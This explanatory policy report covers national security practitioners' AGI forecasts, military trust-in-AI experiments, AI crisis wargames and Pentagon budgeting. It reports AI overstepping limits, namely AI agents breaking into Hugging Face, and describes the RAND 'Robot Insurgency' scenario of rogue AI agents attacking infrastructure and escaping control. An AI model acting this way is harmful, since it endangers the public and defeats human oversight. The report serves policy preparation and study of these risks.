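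The researchers then asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people before 2050. Forty percent of respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 10 percent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. Far more respondents saw a 10 percent chance of AI outside human control within ten years than saw a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, so most of them seem to have been thinking of a loss of control that humanity would survive and perhaps reverse.

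### The 61 percent claim

The press release opens with the claim that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The figure behind this claim, 61 percent, comes from comparing the range in which each respondent put the probability of catastrophe with the range that respondent would find unacceptable for the sake of leadership.

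Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Of those, 45 percent (about 25) put the risk in a higher range than their personal threshold, 16 percent (nine) put it in the same range, and 39 percent (22) put it lower. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place, and repeat in a chart heading, that "most" respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but those 25 people are less than half of the 56 and 23 percent of everyone who took the survey.

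Even the more careful phrase "at or above" may not be accurate for the nine people in the middle, who each chose the same range for both answers. Some of the ranges are wide, so a person who chose "1 percent to under 5 percent" twice might think the risk is 1 percent and be willing to accept 4 percent. Even in a random sample of 56, a figure like this would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and this sample was not random.

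The missing half of the sample could shift the result in either direction. Almost a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the level below 1 percent, while 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher.

The question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including one in which a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described the finding as being about humans losing control of AI, but these respondents worry most about misuse, so some of the risk they reported is probably from misuse.

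Still, about 25 people with long experience of government said the risk of mass death from AI is higher than they would accept in exchange for leading the world in the technology. An official in Washington would find that hard to say in public, and it would not appear in any budget document.

### Threats and red lines

When asked to pick the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, an option that gave biological and cyber weapons as examples. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the option closest to loss of control, and the same share chose security flaws in AI systems. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favored whichever came first, but the 33-point gap between misuse and ceding agency is too large for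 that alone to explain. Respondents chose misuse more often even though their median estimate of the chance of loss of control was one in three.

The leading concern about warfare was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can follow. Sixty-two percent of respondents placed this in their top three concerns. Respondents could also choose red lines, meaning uses of AI they would rule out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

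| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could set off escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal action without human authorisation | 56% |
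| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Nearly all respondents endorsed what is already American policy on nuclear weapons, as Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner point out in their foreword. Only slim majorities supported the two least popular red lines, which closely resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the sample is more cautious about AI than security staff in general, support for either in the wider community could easily be below half.

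The respondents were less cautious about the pace of AI development. Some 38 percent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. The gap between the last two groups is only about three people in a sample of this size, though Shanahan and Reiner describe the preference as "already tilted toward caution". Respondents were more clearly against building AI that is both highly autonomous and general in purpose, which is roughly what the leading AI companies say they are trying to make. Only 10 percent would prioritize it. More than a quarter preferred highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and as many preferred general systems with little autonomy.

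Respondents had the most confidence in testing and evaluating models as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, and the least in international coordination. Still, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Some attached conditions, such as a workable way to enforce the agreements.

### What they wrote in their own words

The most common complaint in the open answers was that government is slow. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Another said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." The multiple-choice answers were consistent with this. When asked about gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response and 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In about a quarter of the comments on what holds back military use of AI, respondents blamed slow procurement.

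Many respondents also thought that the government could not judge AI systems for itself. They described too little spending on test and evaluation, no independent process for checking frontier models, and senior officials without the technical background to question vendors. Several worried that a government that relies on companies to explain AI may also let them shape the rules. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site whose readers run security teams and can act on testing this year, wrote mostly about these problems and cyber defence when it covered the survey, and left out the AGI forecasts.

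Weak testing would matter both for a language model that misreads a report today and for a more capable system that escapes its limits later. The 42 respondents who answered the cyber questions were asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope. None was highly confident that they could, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize these as the views of respondents in general, but they come from a small group, mostly cybersecurity specialists.

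Not everyone thought the government was underestimating AI. One respondent wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. Others considered current systems too unreliable for serious work unless humans check them in detail. One wanted to keep AI out of national security and intelligence decisions altogether.

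A few respondents objected to basing policy on AGI. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. A more practical objection was that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without deciding how likely AGI is.

That last argument is a good one for purchasing. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models works equally well whether officials expect AGI in 2032 or never. The argument also offers a simple explanation of how officials can expect AGI soon and still spend their time deploying chatbots. It is less convincing for decisions that take years to prepare, such as building a team that can test systems much stronger than today's, because when to start depends on when those systems will arrive.

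### A sample that describes its own bias

In the open answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. Yet they belong to that community, and most of them expect AGI by 2032. If they are right about their colleagues, a random sample of the community would have given later dates, so their answers are some of the best evidence that the survey's respondents are not typical of the community.

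The recruitment also seems to have favored people already engaged with AI. Of the 111 respondents, 85 percent work on AI risks and opportunities as part of their job, and 93 percent have engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. The researchers probably would not have invited someone who runs a supply depot or plans ship maintenance. The 239 people who were invited but did not finish the survey probably include a good number who find the subject less pressing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it a convenience sample and do not claim that it represents the wider community.

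The respondents were not a group of alarmed activists, however, since twenty of them think the step to superintelligence will never happen and several dismiss AGI as a marketing term. A sample biased towards people who work on AI policy is also useful for some purposes, because they write the first drafts of AI strategies and their expectations may affect government more than those of a typical military officer. The survey is decent evidence of what these people think, though it is weak evidence about the defence establishment as a whole.

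The survey's timing also affects how to read the answers. It opened shortly after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, when many people in Washington were rethinking what AI could do to computer networks. It closed just before the incidents of July 2026 became public, so answers about losing control might well be higher today.

### Why forecasters give later dates

Professional forecasters asked about AGI that same spring gave much later dates, though the questions they answered were very different from those in the practitioners' survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median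 superforecaster in 2047.

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| What counts as AGI | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful tasks |
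| Limit on cost | None | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides that it exists | Not specified | More than half of the panel |
| Median forecast | 2032 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Other points | 90% chance by 2040 | 25% chance by 2039, on the same condition |

The panel's standard is harder to meet than the practitioners'. An AI that could do everything an ordinary professional does would satisfy most readings of "human-level", but the panel's definition requires it to outperform 90% of professionals in every office occupation and to be sold at a tolerable price. A system that cost fifty times as much as a human analyst could still be AGI in the practitioners' sense, and an intelligence agency might pay that much to learn an enemy's intentions.

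The gap between experts and practitioners is wider than the 2050 figure suggests, because that figure assumes AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that happening and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (medians do not combine exactly), with AGI becoming more likely than not in the later 2050s. The same arithmetic gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, while the median practitioner gave 90 percent by 2040.

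Nobody has put both questions to the same people, so we don't know how much of this gap comes from the definitions. It may be a large part, because the panel takes AI seriously. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. When asked how much AI would matter to society by 2040, the experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans. So experts who put AGI in 2050 think it quite likely that AI will be transformative, or close to it, ten years earlier. A defence planner who took 2050 as the date when AI starts to matter would misread them.

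The panel's forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress. When its survey began, the best AI systems could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, the research group METR had already measured Claude Mythos at just over three hours.

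Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of the professional forecasting community. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the prediction site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which, judging by its title, sets a lower standard than their own. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that has long worked on AI risk, criticises even a Metaculus definition of AGI that includes robotics, arguing that an AI model could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The review adds that the people who forecast on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are therefore comparing one self-selected group with another, and they leave out the 2050 forecast from the organisation that helped to design their survey.

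The panel's questions can also cause confusion. Members are asked to predict what their fellow members will come to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had handled a question of this type, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### How officers judge AI they could use

Of the 42 respondents who answered the nuclear questions, 62 percent listed automation bias (relying too much on a machine's advice) under time pressure among the top three risks. Two experiments have tested how military personnel respond to such advice, but they measured trust in systems that an army could use now or soon, and neither asked about AGI. An officer who distrusts a targeting program because it confuses trucks with tanks may still expect AGI by 2032.

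In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Lushenko teaches at the Army college. Each officer read nine versions of a story in which the Army uses new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The versions varied at random in nine respects, such as how precise the technology was, who regulated it and how many civilians died. After each version, the officer rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate each one's average effect on trust.

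| Change in the story | Average change in trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest civilian deaths instead of almost none | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

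Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust in AI, about six times that of a greater contribution to the mission. Officers trusted AI about equally under international and American regulation, and less with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. The common argument that the armed forces must accept imperfect AI because their rivals will may therefore persuade strategists without making these officers trust the technology more.

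Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. But the scenario in his experiment involves a technology that ground forces use in battle, and he accepts that other scholars may doubt whether attitudes toward it carry over to strategic decisions. The experiment also took place in 2023, before most officers had a language model on their work computers. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the future.

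Too little trust in a system can also kill people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress. Researchers call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion. Ideally, an officer would trust a system about as much as its record deserves.

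To test this, the researchers gave an aircraft recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice could be right or wrong. For comparison, they used 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

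Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets were also more sceptical in the questions that followed. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI and were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

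Two differences between the cadets and the public weaken the comparison. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, cadets identified 77 percent of the planes correctly and the public 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets may have changed their minds less often just because they were better at telling the planes apart. The two groups also answered three years apart, and much of the public's exposure to language models came in between.

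A result from the cadets alone avoids these problems. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public paid little attention to either fact. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. An online exercise worth 0.1 percent of a course grade cannot show how the cadets would behave in combat. But the result suggests that future officers take into account what they are told about how well a system has been tested.

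The two experiments are consistent with the practitioners' survey on this point. War college officers trusted AI more when it was precise, under partial human control and regulated, and cadets relied more on a tested adviser. In the survey, practitioners ranked testing first among safeguards. Military people who have no opinion about AGI should therefore be willing to consider a proposal for better testing.

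### Evidence from outside the United States

Everyone in the practitioners' survey was based in the United States, and there is much less evidence from other countries. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Their attitudes to AI in military decisions depended on much the same considerations as those of the American officers he studied. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, he mentions research on Australian and South Korean soldiers, but describes it as more descriptive than experimental and not specifically about trust. The nine-country survey that provided the comparison group for the West Point study included adults in Chinese and Russian cities, but they were members of the public, and their task was to identify aircraft.

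The British, Australian and Korean studies are about AI that soldiers might use, so the only figures on when security officials expect AGI come from the 111 Americans. None of these studies included Chinese or Russian officers, whose expectations American planners have the most reason to know.

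## What officials do in scenario exercises about advanced AI

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers tell officials that a crisis over advanced AI has begun and ask what they would do, so even someone who thinks AGI is decades away has to decide how to respond. The organisers write the crisis in advance, give each player an office to represent, such as secretary of state, and reveal events in stages called turns. In each turn, the players hear a briefing, argue over their options and have to recommend something before time runs out. Afterwards they discuss how they did and what would have helped.

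Security institutions use these exercises to study events that have no past cases. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans, although officials could foresee many of the forces behind them. They argue that AGI could do the same this decade. Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of his organisation's exercises is to prepare for such events, which doesn't require predicting them.

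### One scenario, from first warning to final decision

RAND runs a series of "Day After" exercises and publishes the results under the name *Infinite Potential*. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Notetakers record what the players argue about, the capabilities they lack and the plans they wish they had.

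*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies cannot say who is responsible.

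In all four runs, the players wanted to know who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. They thought the answer would settle most of their other decisions. If China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war, and they would want to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

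Without knowing who was responsible, players looked for measures that would make sense in any case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which those were, whether the government could shut them down, or how doing so would affect the economy. With nothing more precise to use, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical infrastructure sectors.

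In the second turn, set a week later, the agencies have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted help from companies and foreign governments, and wished they already had a back channel to China for such emergencies. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications that players would need to organise a response.

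Smith and colleagues report what the groups had in common, but not the exact advice each settled on for the president. Broadly, the players chose to attack the agents, shut down systems the agents might use, and seek help abroad, including from China. They agreed less about the public's role. In the two runs that discussed it, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

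Players relied on familiar categories throughout. They looked for a state behind the attack, asked for ways to deter rivals who might take advantage of it, and wanted rules of engagement (instructions on when and how forces may fight) for dealing with the AI. The script encouraged some of this, since RAND's outline of the first turn has the government considering military options against the suspected states. The players' approach was also reasonable given the facts they had. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they asked less familiar questions, such as what might motivate an AI and how to communicate with one.

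Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with six of the 39 in the other three. Results that appeared in every run, such as the concern with attribution, therefore came from officials as well as analysts, but results that appeared in only one or two runs may not have.

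### What players disputed in other crises

RAND has published results from other scenarios in the series in reports titled *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover "Two Moonshots", about a race to AGI, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover "Viral Uplift", about biological weapons. RAND Europe has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe one session in each country in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

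| Scenario | Sessions and players | Crisis | What players asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 players | AI agents attack infrastructure and spread worldwide | Fast attribution and analysis of AI; resilient infrastructure; a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months; an American company then claims to have reached it | Ability to judge claims about AI; a framework for working with developers |
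| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 players | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race for similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 officials each | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a rival model with few safeguards then appears | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis; independent evaluation of models |

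The players in Two Moonshots disagreed most clearly about how to treat long-term risk. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. They also disagreed about how much time they had, which Predd and colleagues trace to their different definitions of AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured acting aggressively, and so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. In this scenario, the vagueness of the term affected what players advised the president to do.

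In Viral Uplift, players argued about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Shenk and colleagues don't report how many players took each side.

The European officials faced a problem much closer to the present that did not involve AGI. The state had publicly backed and funded the company whose model the criminals were using, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also depended on the company's own assessment of its model. They lost most of their leverage in the second turn because the rival model was open-weight, so users could download it and run it themselves. Shamir and colleagues found that, without agreed thresholds, officials spent time debating what they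 were facing instead of responding to it.

Players in both the European exercises and Robot Insurgency asked for government experts who could examine an AI model, a plan written beforehand, and a way to work with the companies involved. A government could therefore use some of the same staff and procedures to prepare for criminals who use today's models and for escaped AI agents. But the exercises may exaggerate this overlap, since players in almost any crisis exercise will probably ask for better information and a plan. Only the Robot Insurgency players asked for capabilities such as a way to fight a rogue AI or understand its motives. These would be of little use against ordinary criminals, so officials who prepared only for misuse would have no obvious reason to develop them.

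### Agreeing on risks while disputing AGI

Some organisers ask officials to discuss future AI without giving them roles to play. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

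In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five versions of 2030 that the groups discussed. In one, AI progress stalls but people use AI much more widely. In another, AI falls just short of AGI, which they define roughly as matching or exceeding people in most or all relevant mental abilities. In the other three, superintelligence exists, and either several companies or states control it, a single one does, or nobody does.

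The group that discussed the stall thought that wider use of AI would transform national security even if the technology hardly improved. Its members worried that institutional inertia might cause security services to miss important changes. Most of the other discussions assumed superintelligence, and participants in those often drew on the Cold War. They compared it to a world in which two states have rival superintelligences, and those considering a rogue superintelligence used old plans for surviving a nuclear war.

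Participants also judged superintelligence by who owned it. Some called Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody in that discussion identified a benefit. Participants discussing American control raised the possibility of a nuclear first strike by a rival and a military coup at home, but they also debated the benefits. Several of those discussing Chinese control thought that Canada's alliance with the United States would reduce the danger if Americans developed superintelligence first. When someone asked what would happen if that alliance weakened, some suggested hoping to be on Washington's good side. As with attribution in RAND's exercise, people were using the distinction between allies and adversaries to make sense of a technology to which it might not apply.

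In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, brought about 80 people to the US Capitol for a panel discussion. They included two members of Congress and experts from security institutions, universities and industry. Although this was not an exercise, participants also had difficulty deciding what they were preparing for.

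According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker defined AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as machines that could deceive governments on a large scale, and a third as a system that greatly speeds up AI research. Some participants thought AGI was too vague or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention. But participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten security, for example through weapons proliferation or loss of control. They suggested tracking specific abilities, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision, instead of waiting for AGI.

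Officials can look for signs that AI is automating research without accepting any forecast of AGI, which gives them a workable way around the dispute over such forecasts. The agreement was fairly undemanding, however, because it is much easier to accept that more capable AI "could" be dangerous than to agree on how much money to take from a current programme to prepare for it. Participants also thought that government work on AI focused mostly on today's systems and lacked robust contingency plans for future ones. They wanted more wargames and a coordination centre modelled partly on the one for counterterrorism.

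### How much the exercises prove

Organisers choose the premise of an exercise, which limits what can be learned from the result. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency, so the players' discussion of it doesn't show that they would have raised it themselves. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which makes an attack like the one in the exercise more plausible, though the break-in was far smaller.

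The Ottawa organisers could have built 30 scenarios from their assumptions about AI's progress, how well people control it and how many developers lead the field. They preferred extreme ones because these were more challenging and more neglected. They also left out a scenario that stops at AGI because they thought superintelligence would probably follow almost at once, a view many experts would dispute. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report the workshop's overarching finding as that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5 percent chance would justify this preparation, which may be right, but the workshop did not test how likely those futures are. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) describes a more modest use for scenarios, which is to question assumptions. Staff from that government foresight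 body led two of the Ottawa discussion groups.

Players also know they are in a game. The deaths in Los Angeles aren't real, and players don't have to answer to reporters or justify an electromagnetic pulse to the hospitals it would affect. This could make them bolder than they would be in office, or more willing to cooperate with China. The exercises are probably more useful for learning which questions officials will ask and which tools they lack than for predicting what they would decide.

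The published results are also a small selection. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says on its website that it has run hundreds of simulations, while the three American reports described here cover 20 sessions. RAND has published reports on other scenarios, but readers cannot tell whether the unreported sessions went differently. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not face exactly the same crisis.

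None of these reports traces a later law, budget or plan to an exercise. Some government actions resemble what players wanted, such as the test range and standard evaluation methods in the June 2026 White House memorandum. But the AI Action Plan recommended government testing of frontier models three months before RAND published its first results from the series. Serving political appointees played in Robot Insurgency and may have taken ideas back to their offices. The organisers in Ottawa and Washington promised not to attribute remarks to individuals, which helps people speak freely but makes any later influence harder to trace.

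The Ottawa workshop has entered public debate, where the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites it as having "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. A reader could take that as the judgment of Canada's security officials, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that their text on the workshop doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

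RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again and may give players some of what earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to attribute the attack. This would help show whether the things players ask for would improve their decisions. To find out whether exercises change what government does, researchers would need to record an agency's plans before its officials play, then compare its later actions with those of a similar agency whose officials did not play.

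## Why defence institutions favour systems they can field now

Officials who took part in simulated AI crises kept asking for experts who could examine a model and for a response plan written in advance. Neither costs much by military standards. Suppose a Pentagon official leaves such an exercise in October 2026 wanting a permanent team of 50 engineers to test AI systems far more capable than today's. She will find that team much harder to get than a better chatbot for her office, and views about AGI are only part of the reason.

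### The budget process

The Pentagon decides what to spend through planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), which grew out of a process that Robert McNamara set up in 1961 as defence secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes PPBE's four phases.

1. **Planning.** The under secretary for policy turns the president's and the secretary's strategies into guidance on what to invest in and what to give up.
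2. **Programming.** Each service or agency writes a five-year plan of its programmes, staff and costs, and an office of analysts reviews it.
3. **Budgeting.** The comptroller's staff turn the first year of the plan into a request, which usually goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February.
4. **Execution.** The department spends the money from October and reviews the results.

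A budget cycle usually begins more than two years before the fiscal year it funds, so our official's best chance is the budget for fiscal 2029. She needs support in the planning guidance, then a place in her agency's five-year plan during 2027, then a line in the request that reaches Congress in February 2028. If Congress passes the budget on time, she can start hiring in October 2028.

An official seeking money for work on transformative AI has to specify what she is buying at every stage. Analysts need a headcount and a price, the comptroller's staff check that the agency can spend the money within the year, and Congress votes funds for stated purposes. For military equipment, a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the services also confirm the need in turn. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) says that establishing needs and choosing systems to meet them can take one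 to two years. Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defence until January 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. The Pentagon began to overhaul the joint part of this system in August 2025, so the figure may now be lower. The official has a harder time meeting these requirements than a drone builder, who can describe a drone's range and price, because she does not know what her engineers will be testing or how much computing power they will need.

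Congress has good reason to insist on specifics before it funds a programme. In July 2023, Senate appropriators refused to let the Pentagon start programmes freely outside the annual review, saying this "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over public money. A fund for unspecified future AI needs would raise the same objection.

Late budgets add to the delay. When Congress misses the October deadline, it normally passes a continuing resolution, which funds existing programmes at their current levels. These resolutions generally prohibit new programmes, as the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) explains, so an office can keep paying for the chatbot it already has while a new testing team has to wait. By the time Hicks launched her own reform in 2023, the department had spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions since 2011. The 2024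 budget came six months late, and Congress never passed a regular one for 2025.

The commission, which Congress created to examine the process, also found that the process counteracts short-term thinking, because officials have to work out what a decision will cost over several years. The five-year plan behind the next budget request covers fiscal 2028 to 2032, and 2032 is the median year by which respondents to the practitioners' survey saw an even chance of AGI. Officials are therefore already planning for 2032, but they have to name what they expect to buy that year.

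### What two years means for AI

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and several estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. The number of doublings in a budget cycle is the lead time divided by the doubling time, and task length grows by a factor of two raised to that number.

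| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 doublings, a factor of 64 | 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 11 |
| 30 months (budget six months late) | 7.5 doublings, a factor of about 181 | 4.3 doublings, a factor of about 20 |

If the engineers planned their tests around models that could handle one-hour tasks, then by the time they started work, models could handle tasks of 64 hours (eight working days) on the faster trend, or 11 hours on the slower one. Both figures are extrapolations. METR's current tasks do not give reliable measurements above about 16 hours, and the best models had reached that limit by May 2026. The tasks are also tidier than most military work, so models that can handle tasks 64 times as long would not necessarily be 64 times as useful.

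Slow budgeting is much less of a problem for buying AI than for preparing for it. The Pentagon rents commercial models, so it can offer staff a new one under an existing contract within 30 days of release, as Hegseth has ordered. But it has to plan for test staff, laboratories and secure buildings years ahead. The budget process therefore favours deployment over preparation, even if everyone involved thinks both are important.

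### How Replicator got round the delay

The department can move faster when someone powerful insists. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, within two years to help deter China. Her staff had watched other offices dilute or delay earlier reforms, so they worked on the plan quietly and for a time called it "The Thing". According to Hicks and Sherman, no single office could guarantee that a programme would succeed, although many could stop one on their own.

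Hicks ran the scheme with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Their staff held a single secure call with the people who would normally approve a need in sequence. Hicks approved the first systems that December, less than four months after her announcement, and troops began receiving them in spring 2024. The 2024 budget was late, so her staff took much of the early money from underspent accounts. The effort was to cost about $1 billion over two years.

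It is unclear whether Replicator met its target. WTMA's *Trump Pushes Massive Drone Surge Despite Replicator Issues* (2025), published on an American radio station's website, reports that a Congressional Research Service review found only "hundreds" of systems in the field by the August 2025 deadline. Hicks and Sherman say that the programme was on track when they left office and that they do not know what happened afterwards. They have an interest in its reputation, but they also quote a former official who put deliveries at "hundreds" by June 2025, with thousands more on contract.

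Even if the programme missed its target, it showed that officials could do in four months what normally takes a year or more. They were fast partly because they had chosen something nearly ready. Before the launch, Hicks's team checked that suitable systems were already in the department's current or proposed budgets. The programme's charter required each round to address a need that would arise within a single five-year plan and that commercial technology might help meet sooner. Our official's engineers would have struggled to pass the budget check, because they would be preparing for systems that do not exist.

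### Threats without an enemy

Intelligence analysts usually judge a threat by an adversary's capability and intent. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either is zero, so is the threat, which explains why American planners do not worry about Britain's nuclear missiles. An AI system that has escaped control may have no intent that an analyst would recognise as hostile, in which case the formula gives zero, or no answer, however capable the system is.

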